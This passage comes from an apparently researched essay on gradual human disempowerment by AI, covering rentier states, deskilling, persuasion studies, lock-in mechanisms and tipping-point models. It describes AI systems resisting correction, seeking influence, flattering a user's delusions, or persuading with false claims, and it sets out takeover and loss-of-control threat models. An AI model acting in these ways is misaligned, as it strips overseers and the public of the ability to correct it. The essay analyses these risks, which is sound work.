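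Governments also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and may turn against a government that mistreats the communities they come from. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken both restraints. They also think governments will find AI attractive because AI under their control won't take bribes, build a rival power base or object on grounds of conscience.

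In a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that once AI does the work, powerful people and institutions lose their incentive to invest in everyone else. They called this general problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor growth or unaccountable governments. The closest comparison is with rentier states, which live on revenue from such resources.

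Irwin and colleagues also use this comparison, but they claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. A rentier government can buy loyalty with public jobs and subsidies, and many Saudis live comfortably even though they cannot vote their rulers out. Their position is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

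Research on the resource curse gives only partial support for the wider argument. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for other differences between them. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that rising resource income had not generally made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in many countries took over oil revenue that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right, having a valuable resource doesn't make a government less accountable unless the government controls the revenue. The way governments collect and spend AI revenue would then be especially important.

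Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with capable institutions when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969. The state puts its oil revenue into a public investment fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Norway shows that a government can receive enormous sums without becoming less answerable to its citizens. But it still taxes their wages, hires them as officials and relies on them as soldiers, so we can't infer from Norway how a state that needed neither their taxes nor their work would behave.

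No government was close to that position by the end of 2026. An NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite found that AI and data centres were major considerations for more than half of voters in the November US elections. About two weeks later, Trahan published her plan to protect stricter state laws. Voters could still influence AI policy, and the country still depended on them for most of its taxes and its entire army.

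Irwin and colleagues want AI to be taxed before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Their proposed tax would apply when people buy AI services for their own use, so government revenue would still depend on people having money to spend, whereas a tax on trade between automated firms would not create that dependence. Norway decided who would own its oil before the revenue arrived. A country that waited until AI supplied most of its revenue would be making a similar decision about AI when its people had much less bargaining power.

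## Why might people not notice, or be unable to turn back?

A country that failed to tax AI in time could still do so later, provided its voters noticed what they were losing and could make a government act. Much the same goes for badly chosen proxies, unreviewed loans and captured regulators. They do damage for as long as they last, but they become a catastrophe only if people can no longer undo them. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could produce this kind of lock-in:

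1. **Collective action problems.** An institution that gives up a harmful AI system on its own falls behind those that keep theirs.
2. **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from such systems use their influence to block restrictions.
3. **Genuine ambiguity.** Reasonable people disagree about whether anything is wrong.
4. **Dependency and deskilling.** Society can't function without the systems, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace them.
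5. **Opposition to taking back influence.** AI systems resist correction because it would make them do worse by their own objectives.

Clarke thinks competition, capture and ambiguity mainly explain why people would put off a correction, while dependency and opposition explain why they might never make one. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, also gave dependency and opposition as his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

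### When the indicators really do improve

In the future Clarke describes, people are for a while better off than they are today. Health statistics, incomes, life satisfaction and the reported sense of security all look excellent, because AI systems are optimising these figures. Anyone who thinks society is going wrong has little evidence against them beyond a feeling that life could be better. Clarke compares this to the long argument over whether capitalism's growth will produce the technology to repair its damage in time. Such disagreement makes collective action harder, since few governments will restrict AI if half their voters believe it is why they live so well. Misinformation could make matters worse, even without creating false beliefs, by distracting people who are trying to understand the problem.

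People might not notice that they are losing control, because accurate statistics can keep improving while it happens. An AI-run health service could cure more patients every year even if no doctor or minister could any longer change its priorities. Official statistics cover health, income and crime, but include very little about whether people could still change course.

*Who's in Charge?* found something similar in individual conversations. The researchers, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations and rated each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, for example because the chatbot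 confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Some conversations showed that users had come to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and most of these users showed no regret. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it.

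Users nevertheless gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than average. A company that trained its chatbot on approval could therefore make this problem worse while its satisfaction figures rose. Among the conversations that users rated, the share that was risky also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but a change in who leaves ratings might explain it.

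These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would still be 76,000. They mostly measure what might happen to a user, as judged by the same company's models, and the researchers could see only what users typed. An electorate also has advantages a lonely user lacks, such as years to think and other people to talk to. The study therefore makes it more plausible that people would approve of losing control, but it can't show that a whole society would.

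### Dependency and lost skills

Clarke illustrates dependency by imagining new research that finds our use of electricity will make the distant future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to refute the research, but hardly anyone would switch the power off. A shutdown would throw society into disorder and could make war more likely, so keeping electricity might be reasonable even for someone who wished nobody had ever adopted it.

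AI could create a deeper dependency because it would replace the people who know how to do the work. Once AI systems do most medical and legal work, closing the medical and law schools saves money, and the last people who could take over eventually retire.

Suppose a country would gain 100 by taking its courts back from AI. Doing so would cost 20 today, because many judges and clerks still know the work, but the cost rises by 10% a year as they leave. If people take ten years to agree that something is wrong, the cost is 52 and turning back is still worthwhile. The cost passes 100 after about 17 years and reaches 135 after twenty. A sensible government would by then leave the courts as they are, though almost everyone might wish it had acted sooner. Slowing the rise to 5% a year, perhaps by having human judges hear some of the cases, would give the country about 33 years to act before the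 cost passes 100.

Nobody in this example resists the change. While the situation is ambiguous, the country lets the period pass in which it could easily have turned back, and its dependency then makes turning back difficult. It could still reverse its decision, but it is no longer willing to make the sacrifices this would require.

Some lost skills don't matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want using satellite navigation. A loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values and act on that judgment. For example, a bank regulator needs to be able to recognise an unfair loan decision.

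Skills can fade even among experts who are still working. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these procedures. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Hospitalist quotes two of the researchers, who had expected at most a small effect because every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

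The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling. The study's researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

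Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, people may become less attentive while they rely on AI and recover afterwards. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants to turn back within a few years. But all of these doctors had learned the procedure before they had AI. Neither study shows how well people would cope if they had never learned to work without AI, which is the situation Clarke worries about.

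### Who would resist a correction?

An AI system could oppose people without disliking them. Suppose a police system's objective is to minimise complaints. Complaints will probably rise if officials switch it off, so preventing that serves its objective. How it responds depends on how far ahead it plans. Clarke thinks a system that only has to keep complaints down until the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but wouldn't plan a long campaign against reform. A more general system with a longer horizon could divide the public's attention between issues, cut funding for research into better objectives, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement.

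People would also resist turning back. Companies that profit from the systems would have reason to lobby against it, and so would many households if they lived on dividends from automated firms. A pensioner might agree that people should take back control of the economy and still vote against any plan that cut their pension.

AI systems and the people who defend them would both benefit from changing other people's minds, and AI has become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes,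 and then rated their agreement again.

AI increased people's agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics. Ordinary online workers increased it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, still about four points behind it.

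AI seems to be more persuasive than humans because it makes more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised their donations to Save the Children by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

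Most of this persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. One conversation would therefore do little to keep an electorate opposed to reform, though the researchers haven't tested repeated conversations. The AI models produced arguments for whatever position the researchers chose, so reformers could use them too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the outcome might then depend on the companies that build the models, because they decide which positions a model can be used to argue for.

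### When AI produces the culture

People might stop wanting to change course even if nobody set out to persuade them. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, such as a good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to keep them going, which has limited the harm they could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. Likewise, a community whose beliefs stopped its members from working would grow poor and fall behind its neighbours.

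Ideas that harm their believers tend to die out when they also make those believers poorer. This limit weakens if AI systems write most of what people read and hear, choose who sees it, and do the work that keeps society running. An idea could then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily or because it holds people's attention. It could survive even if it left its believers idle and miserable, because their country would be no poorer. People have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda, but AI might produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people can learn to recognise them.

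Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The example is small, because Sydney's spread still depended largely on people finding it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour.

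In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that cultural loss of control is hard to notice because culture shapes what people want. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but a change in culture may just feel like a change of taste. Sahoo concludes that safeguards have to be in place beforehand, because people may never feel a loss that would make them demand any.

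The difficulty is real, but the argument makes cultural capture very hard to test, because if people who are content with their culture may have been captured by it, their contentment can never count as evidence against capture. Parents, churches and advertisers have always shaped what people want, and many people have still rejected what they grew up with. Sahoo also treats it as established that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. That is too confident, given that experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on hostility between political camps when posts were ranked differently.

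### Three precedents

Clarke supports the five mechanisms with three historical cases in which people failed to stop a harmful change, but none of the cases is a close match for AI.

**Climate change** shows how competition, lobbying and doubt can delay a response. Companies that burned fossil fuels could undercut those that didn't, and according to a figure Clarke cites, five oil companies had spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010. Scientists agreed only in the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to warming. By the time governments began to act, some of the damage was irreversible. Clarke acknowledges, though, that it was irreversible for physical reasons, and that nothing comparable would keep people from reforming an institution. The doubt was also easier to resolve than it might be with AI. Oil companies could dispute the temperature record but didn't produce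 it, whereas AI systems may produce the figures people use to judge them.

**Agriculture** is a better precedent for dependency. Early farmers seem to have had more epidemics and harder physical work than hunter-gatherers, and probably ate worse, although researchers disagree about the skeletal evidence. Farming spread anyway because it supported more people, and large communities displaced small ones. After some generations, a farming community had too many people to live by hunting and had forgotten much of what hunters needed to know. It was stuck with farming for thousands of years, although no one forced it to continue. But these societies depended on their farmers' labour, so the farmers kept the kind of leverage that AI might take away. Their distant descendants also became far healthier and richer than hunter-gatherers had been.

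**The colonisation of New Zealand** is the only one of the three in which a people lost control of their future to someone else. In 1769 the Māori were the only inhabitants. They welcomed much of the early trade with the British, which made them richer at first. No tribe could safely refuse to trade, because those without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. The tribes paid for British goods partly in land, often at absurdly low prices. Clarke reports that in 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 of today's New Zealand dollars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future.

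Shah thought this fitted the AI case surprisingly well. But the British had their own aims and an empire behind them, so the precedent is good only if AI systems, or the people who own them, would act as the settlers did. The loss has also been partly reversed. Since 1975 a tribunal has heard Māori complaints about breaches of the treaty, and governments have returned some land and paid compensation. But that redress depended on the consent of a state in which the Māori were by then a minority.

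### Does lock-in require AI that seeks power?

Some critics of Clarke's list argue that none of the mechanisms would last forever unless AI systems sought power. Competition and disagreement can delay a reform for decades, but it isn't obvious why they should get worse over centuries. A society that depends on AI can change what the AI does without giving it up, as YouTube did with its recommendations. Better-aligned AI wouldn't fix capture, which is a failure of the people in charge. The remaining mechanism, opposition from AI systems, is influence-seeking by definition. On this view, Christiano's story about proxies ends in catastrophe only if AI systems come to seek influence, as they do in his other story.

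This is a strong objection to the idea that bad proxies could cause permanent harm by themselves, but it is less convincing about gradual loss of control in general. Early farmers were stuck for thousands of years without an opponent, though unlike modern governments they had no way to decide together to stop. The opponents could also be people. In a state that no longer needed soldiers or taxpayers, a small group and its chosen heirs could use AI systems that had no goals of their own to hold power much longer than rulers can now.

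The condition may also be easier to meet than the objection suggests. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Clarke's post that anyone seeking economic, political or military gain has strong incentives to build systems that make long-term plans in the real world. Such systems are the most likely to prevent a correction because doing so serves their objectives. If Kosoy is right, developers might produce influence-seeking AI just by building what their customers will pay for.

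### Is there time to fix a slow problem?

A slow decline gives people many chances to notice it and respond. They have done so before, even when an industry lobbied against them and they relied on its technology every day. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this, but in 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and later to end nearly all of it. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

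People gradually losing control would also have increasingly capable AI to help them. It could look for early signs of trouble, train new judges more cheaply or run the courts under better objectives. In the courts example, any of these could lower the cost of turning back to below 100 again, so a country that had missed its chance might get another. Hackenburg and colleagues write that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, although the accuracy of the models they tested varied widely.

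The ozone case had features that AI may lack. Scientists could measure the damage with their own instruments, only a few companies made most of the gases, and substitutes were available. AI advisers would help least where people most needed help, because someone who can't tell whether an AI-run court is fair may also be unable to tell whether an AI auditor's report on it is right. People could address this by using auditors from a rival developer and keeping enough human experts to check a sample of the auditors' work, but they would have to arrange it before the experts were gone.

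Clarke is unsure whether a slower pace would help. People may get no warning before a catastrophe if change is very fast, but they may ignore the warnings if it is very slow. On balance, he suspects that faster change is worse, because institutions respond slowly even when people are alarmed. He suggests describing the likely early signs in advance so that people recognise them.

Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Companies and regulators responded within weeks when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, but economists still couldn't agree on whether AI was holding back the hiring of young workers.

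## How do these failures reinforce one another?

Each failure is more dangerous when it disables the remedy for another. A country where most income goes to the owners of machines can still tax those owners, as long as they haven't captured the government. Voters can still replace a captured government, as long as they can tell what it has done. Several writers have modelled how this could happen, but nobody has fitted any of their models to data, so the models can show what follows from certain assumptions but not how likely those outcomes are.

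### Three ways to lose control without a takeover

The broadest of these models, a flow chart from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, traces paths from hypotheses about AI to possible catastrophes. One branch covers takeovers, in which a project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead great enough to overcome all opposition. The other branch, called loss of control, applies only if nobody gains such a lead, and it has three possible endings.

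| Ending | What happens | Needs misaligned AI? | Needs dependence on AI? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | AI systems that pursue proxies send civilisation irreversibly off course | Yes | Probably | The proxies diverge far enough from what people want |
| Correlated automation failure | Many AI systems together take power from people | Yes | Probably | The systems seek influence |
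| Extreme competition | People use AI to get what they want, but their rivalry destroys most of what they value | No | No | The rivalry is intense enough |

The first two endings correspond to the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the third to Alexander's essay on Moloch. Dependence on AI matters because people who can manage without it can switch it off or rebuild after it fails. The project's members expect more dependence if companies gain a lot by removing people from decisions and if AI makes the economy grow very fast.

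Whether AI ends up misaligned depends partly on whether people can correct it as they go. Correction is harder when systems hide their faults and when rapid progress in capabilities leaves little time to react. In this diagram, rapid progress also does harm by making society more dependent on systems that need correcting.

However, the diagram's arrows run from causes to outcomes, so it can't show one failure reinforcing another, such as a misleading crime statistic weakening a regulator. Governments appear mainly as an obstacle to a takeover by a single project. Members of the project that produced the diagram acknowledge that its logic is too binary. The diagram also leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some AI systems are aligned and others aren't.

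### Loops between the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues focus more on how the economy, the state and culture affect one another than on the AI systems. Companies lobby governments and buy advertising and media outlets. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Governments decide which contracts courts will enforce and what schools teach. Public attitudes influence elections, and a stigma against an industry can stop it from hiring talented people.

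Kulveit and colleagues argue that links like these will transmit harmful influence as readily as good, though they normally seem reassuring because each institution can restrain the others. Suppose the lenders who dropped human review spend some of their extra profit lobbying for a law that counts an AI system's check as review. Once the law passes, careful lenders lose their last reason to employ reviewers. Lenders' profits rise again, and so do their lobbying budgets. Meanwhile, the industry can advertise to borrowers that human reviewers were slow and biased, which may be true.

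Remedies can also move a problem instead of solving it. Payments funded by taxes on AI, for example, would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on the state. If people also ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it power over what they can read about the state itself. They could respond by making government more democratic, but that would give public opinion more influence over policy just as AI was changing public opinion.

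The links between these systems can also carry good influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. But scientists, courts and governments eventually prevailed, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. The argument that failures will keep reinforcing one another therefore also depends on the claim that companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to hand more over to AI, leaving no institution strong enough to correct the others. These incentives are real, but nobody has yet seen them weaken all three systems at once.

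It is also unclear where such a loop would begin. In March 2026, Sahoo called governments' preference for dealing with visible crises the primary mechanism. Three months later, Sahoo called culture the entry point, arguing that distorted values lead to bad politics, bad politics to bad economic regulation, and bad regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts values further. Neither paper has the data to settle the question, which matters to a government that can protect only one institution and has to choose which.

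### From small harms to a sudden collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposes an "accumulative" model, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. In this model, a disturbance in the economic, political or military system spreads to the others and grows as they react to it, until the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

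Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which combines several harms that would not end civilisation on their own. Faked content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices, such as mirrors and refrigerators, and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance, economic instability and violations of people's rights add to the strain.

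The country that Kulveit and colleagues imagine has excellent services and little crime, whereas people in Kasirzadeh's scenario have plenty to complain about in the years before the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh doesn't expect their complaints to help much. In one of her feedback loops, citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. Her graph of the decline includes temporary recoveries, but it is only illustrative and has no units of time. The model also has no measure of how much resilience remains or how large the final trigger must be, so almost any bad year would seem consistent with it.

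Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a small precedent in the crash of 6 May 2010, when one very large sale set off a chain of selling by trading algorithms. American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The crash is a good example of how a system that changes slowly, as markets did over years of switching to automated trading, can fail within minutes. It is a poor example of irreversible collapse, because prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, which the exchange had set up in advance.

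### Following a failure step by step

Chin also maps a pathway to gradual loss of control, from capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford what they need to survive. Although Chin classifies the risk as non-linear and the product of many interacting agents, the pathway is a simple chain with no loops or probabilities, based on the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its most useful point is that most protection has to come later in the chain, from how society uses AI and provides for people who lose their income. This is because a government can restrict an AI model's ability to help with bioweapons, but hardly anyone wants to stop AI from being useful at work.

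STAMP, a method used by safety engineers, treats an organisation as a control system in which a controller gives instructions, something carries them out, and sensors report the results. An accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI.

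In a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, the managers are the controller and the complaint figures are one of the sensors. Suppose an automated complaints desk is so tiring to deal with that borrowers stop complaining. The managers see fewer complaints, conclude that the loans are fair and cut the number of reviewers. A bad measurement has caused a loss of control, although nobody disobeyed an order. The method is harder to apply to a whole economy, which contains several AI agents and has no single controller. Barrett and colleagues say they haven't yet fully dealt with systems that have either feature.

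Sienicki and Sienicki compare AI's capabilities with society's capacity to monitor and restrain them. The gap widens if capabilities grow faster, but they admit that nobody can calculate it because neither has an agreed scale. In their account of gradual loss, people first transfer authority to AI, then lose much of their agency, and finally lose every realistic way of getting it back. They demand separate evidence for each step, which is useful here because people reasoning about reinforcing loops may treat evidence of the first step as evidence of the last. They don't estimate how likely any step is.

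### A simple model with a tipping point

None of these models can tell us when a decline would feed on itself and when people would reverse it. A single equation can illustrate the difference. Let *x* be the share of influence over society's future that lies outside human control, so that 0 means people have all of it and 1 means they have none:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*g* − *k*(1 − *x*)]

Here *g* is the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI, and *k* is the strength of people's efforts to correct course. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow at first, when there are few rivals to copy, and again near the end, when there is little left to hand over. The reinforcement comes from the term *k*(1 − *x*). People can correct course only with the influence they still have, so each loss of influence makes the next one harder to prevent.

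The two forces balance when *x* = 1 − *g*/*k*. If *g* is 0.06 a year and *k* is 0.10, the tipping point is *x* = 0.40. Correction is stronger below that point, so *x* shrinks, and competition is stronger above it, so *x* grows. If *g* is at least as large as *k*, *x* always grows, however little people have lost so far.

The table follows two societies that start on either side of the tipping point.

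| Years | Influence outside human control, starting at 38% | Influence outside human control, starting at 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 50 | 34% | 47% |
| 100 | 22% | 63% |
| 150 | 8% | 92% |

After fifty years, neither society has moved more than five percentage points, so people in either would have trouble telling which way theirs was heading.

A society can also end up past the tipping point without any change in *x*, because the tipping point can move. Suppose a society's *x* is 0.25. If fiercer competition raises *g* to 0.07, the tipping point falls to 0.30 and the society still recovers. If regulatory capture instead lowers *k* to 0.085, the tipping point falls to 0.29 and the society also recovers. But if both happen, the tipping point falls to 0.18, which is below 0.25, so *x* starts to grow.

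*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) finds a similar threshold in people's capacity to adapt. AI assistance reduces this capacity when it replaces people's own exploration. Above a critical level of assistance, the capacity always falls to zero, just as *x* always grows when *g* is at least *k*. Below that level, people with enough capacity can maintain it, but those who drop below a minimum continue to lose it.

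The agreement between the two models is weak evidence about real societies. Both have a threshold because both assume that people who have lost more find it harder to recover. The values of *g* and *k* above are invented, and nobody knows how to measure *x*.

### What if people fight back?

Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing scenarios in which feedback only ever makes matters worse. He thinks both accounts treat people almost as onlookers, even though new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

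People might also act before AI has done much harm. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, fear of advanced AI could change whether and how companies develop it. Jedlička calls the point at which such expectations redirect AI development a "social singularity".

His charge is slightly unfair, because both accounts mention resistance. But in *Gradual Disempowerment* the state can predict protests and shut them down, and in Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop resistance makes things worse. Neither account explores what would happen if resistance succeeded.

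The equation has the same fault, since *k* stays constant however much influence people lose. If they resist more as their losses grow, so that *k* becomes 0.10(1 + 3*x*), the tipping point moves from 0.40 to about 0.83. A society that had lost half its influence would then recover instead of losing the rest.

A backlash can also halt the loss of control when competition is very strong. With *g* at 0.12 and *k* fixed at 0.10, *x* always grows. With the backlash, *x* settles at about 0.12 and stays there unless a shock pushes it past 0.54. People lose some control but keep most of it, an outcome that the original equation doesn't allow.

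Resistance might work less well than this. In the table, *g* is 0.06 throughout.

| How correction responds as people lose influence | Corrective strength *k* | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Resistance grows | 0.10(1 + 3*x*) | 0.83 |
| Resistance grows, but automated policing increasingly suppresses it | 0.10[1 + 3*x*(1 − *x*)] | 0.64 |
| Resistance provokes repression that weakens correction | 0.10(1 − 0.5*x*) | 0.30 |

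Kulveit and colleagues describe the danger of automated policing, and repression matches Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop. In the case of repression, people would have been safer if resistance had not grown.

Jedlička says that resistance could fail, and that a suppressed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a rival bloc of "AI-loyalists", backed by money and political power. Conflict therefore makes the future harder to predict, but not necessarily better. Jedlička expects countries to diverge because their institutions differ. The European Union's stronger protection for workers, for example, might soften the shock of lost jobs. In the model, each country would then have its own *g* and *k*, although competition from less careful countries could still raise *g* everywhere.

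### Is a backlash forming?

Americans have become more wary of AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But worried people may still use AI every day, and they may disagree about what they want from their government.

Strikes are better evidence because they cost the strikers money. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days. Pay was a central issue, but they also won limits on AI. Studios can't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it. The studios gave way partly because they had few finished scripts and still needed people to write more. The strike is good evidence that workers can resist AI before it can replace them, but much weaker evidence of what they could do afterwards.

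Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed about $98 billion worth of American projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than it had counted in the previous two years. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a blocked one may move to another county. Residents object mostly to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. A company could meet all these complaints by paying for its own power plant, and the data centre would still replace just as many workers. But people who oppose data centres for different reasons can still slow construction together.

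Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. He concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but thinks they could grow if they merge with other grievances, such as surveillance or censorship. So *k* may be rising in some places, but nobody has yet shown that it rises as people lose influence, the assumption that moved the tipping point to 0.83.

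### Which factors would decide the outcome?

Some critics complain that accounts of gradual loss of control never name the critical factors. A world with more AI could be better run, since AI might manage complicated institutions better than people do and make cooperation easier. Inequality could also rise without humanity as a whole losing control. The critics argue that if the danger is real, those who warn of it should be able to name something measurable, such as how well the most widely used AI advisers score on a test of good judgment, and say what result would make them less worried.

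The complaint is largely fair. MTAIR lists conditions for each ending but not how strong they must be, and Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as a question for future research. The equation suggests that competitive pressure and the strength of correction both affect where the tipping point lies, but it moved furthest when correction changed in response to people's losses.

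The Luddites' employers could run the new machines with fewer skilled workers, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the protesters and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Luddites lost, while the screenwriters, whom the studios still needed, won much of what they asked for. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that resistance works best before people become easy to replace.

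## Could it happen if every AI system did what its user wants?

The screenwriters would have lost their leverage to an AI system that wrote scripts exactly as the studios asked. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar could happen to humanity as a whole, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend is therefore "not sufficient" to keep people in control. Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after spending a couple of days on their paper. He argues that every convincing version of the scenario either requires misaligned AI or ends with a few people in charge.

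Both sides expect that most people could lose their wages and much of their political influence. They disagree about whether presidents, chief executives and large shareholders would keep their power. The outcome if they do is called power concentration. Otherwise it is universal disempowerment, in which nobody can change where society is going. Kulveit and colleagues think universal disempowerment deserves more attention than it gets, because AI labour may be too fast, too extensive and too complex for anyone to oversee.

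Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If each of those had a 20% chance, it would have a 2% chance. A co-author of the paper objected that a risk doesn't have to match the largest ones to be worth considering, and Davidson qualified his summary. He also credits the paper with identifying a new route to power concentration, in which the elite never plots to seize power but lets markets and culture push everyone else aside.

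The two outcomes also call for different remedies. Limits on what a president may order government AI systems to do would guard against power concentration, but they would not help in a country where the president's orders no longer had any effect.

### Why would leaders let it happen?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control if their AI were aligned. Each could ask a truthful AI adviser, more capable than any human expert, where current policies were heading. If they were about to lose power, they would find out in time to prevent it, and they would have selfish reasons to act. Cooperation would be easier because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. Even if they failed to agree, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take control of whatever the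 delegates had won.

Being able to see the danger hasn't always been enough to avoid it. Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, made this point about the landed aristocrats in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But the aristocrats had no superhuman adviser to tell them what to buy, so their example is weak evidence about people who would have one.

A better reply is that a well-informed leader might still accept a bad deal. One co-author imagined people choosing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting their AI do whatever it wanted with what they owned. Each person who accepted would put pressure on the others, who would need power now to have any later. Leaders who would all gain from cooperating might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson answered that someone with aligned AI could hand over to a system that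 represented their interests. The co-author thought a trustworthy system might perform worse than a reckless one, so people would still face the choice.

### What does it cost to stay in charge?

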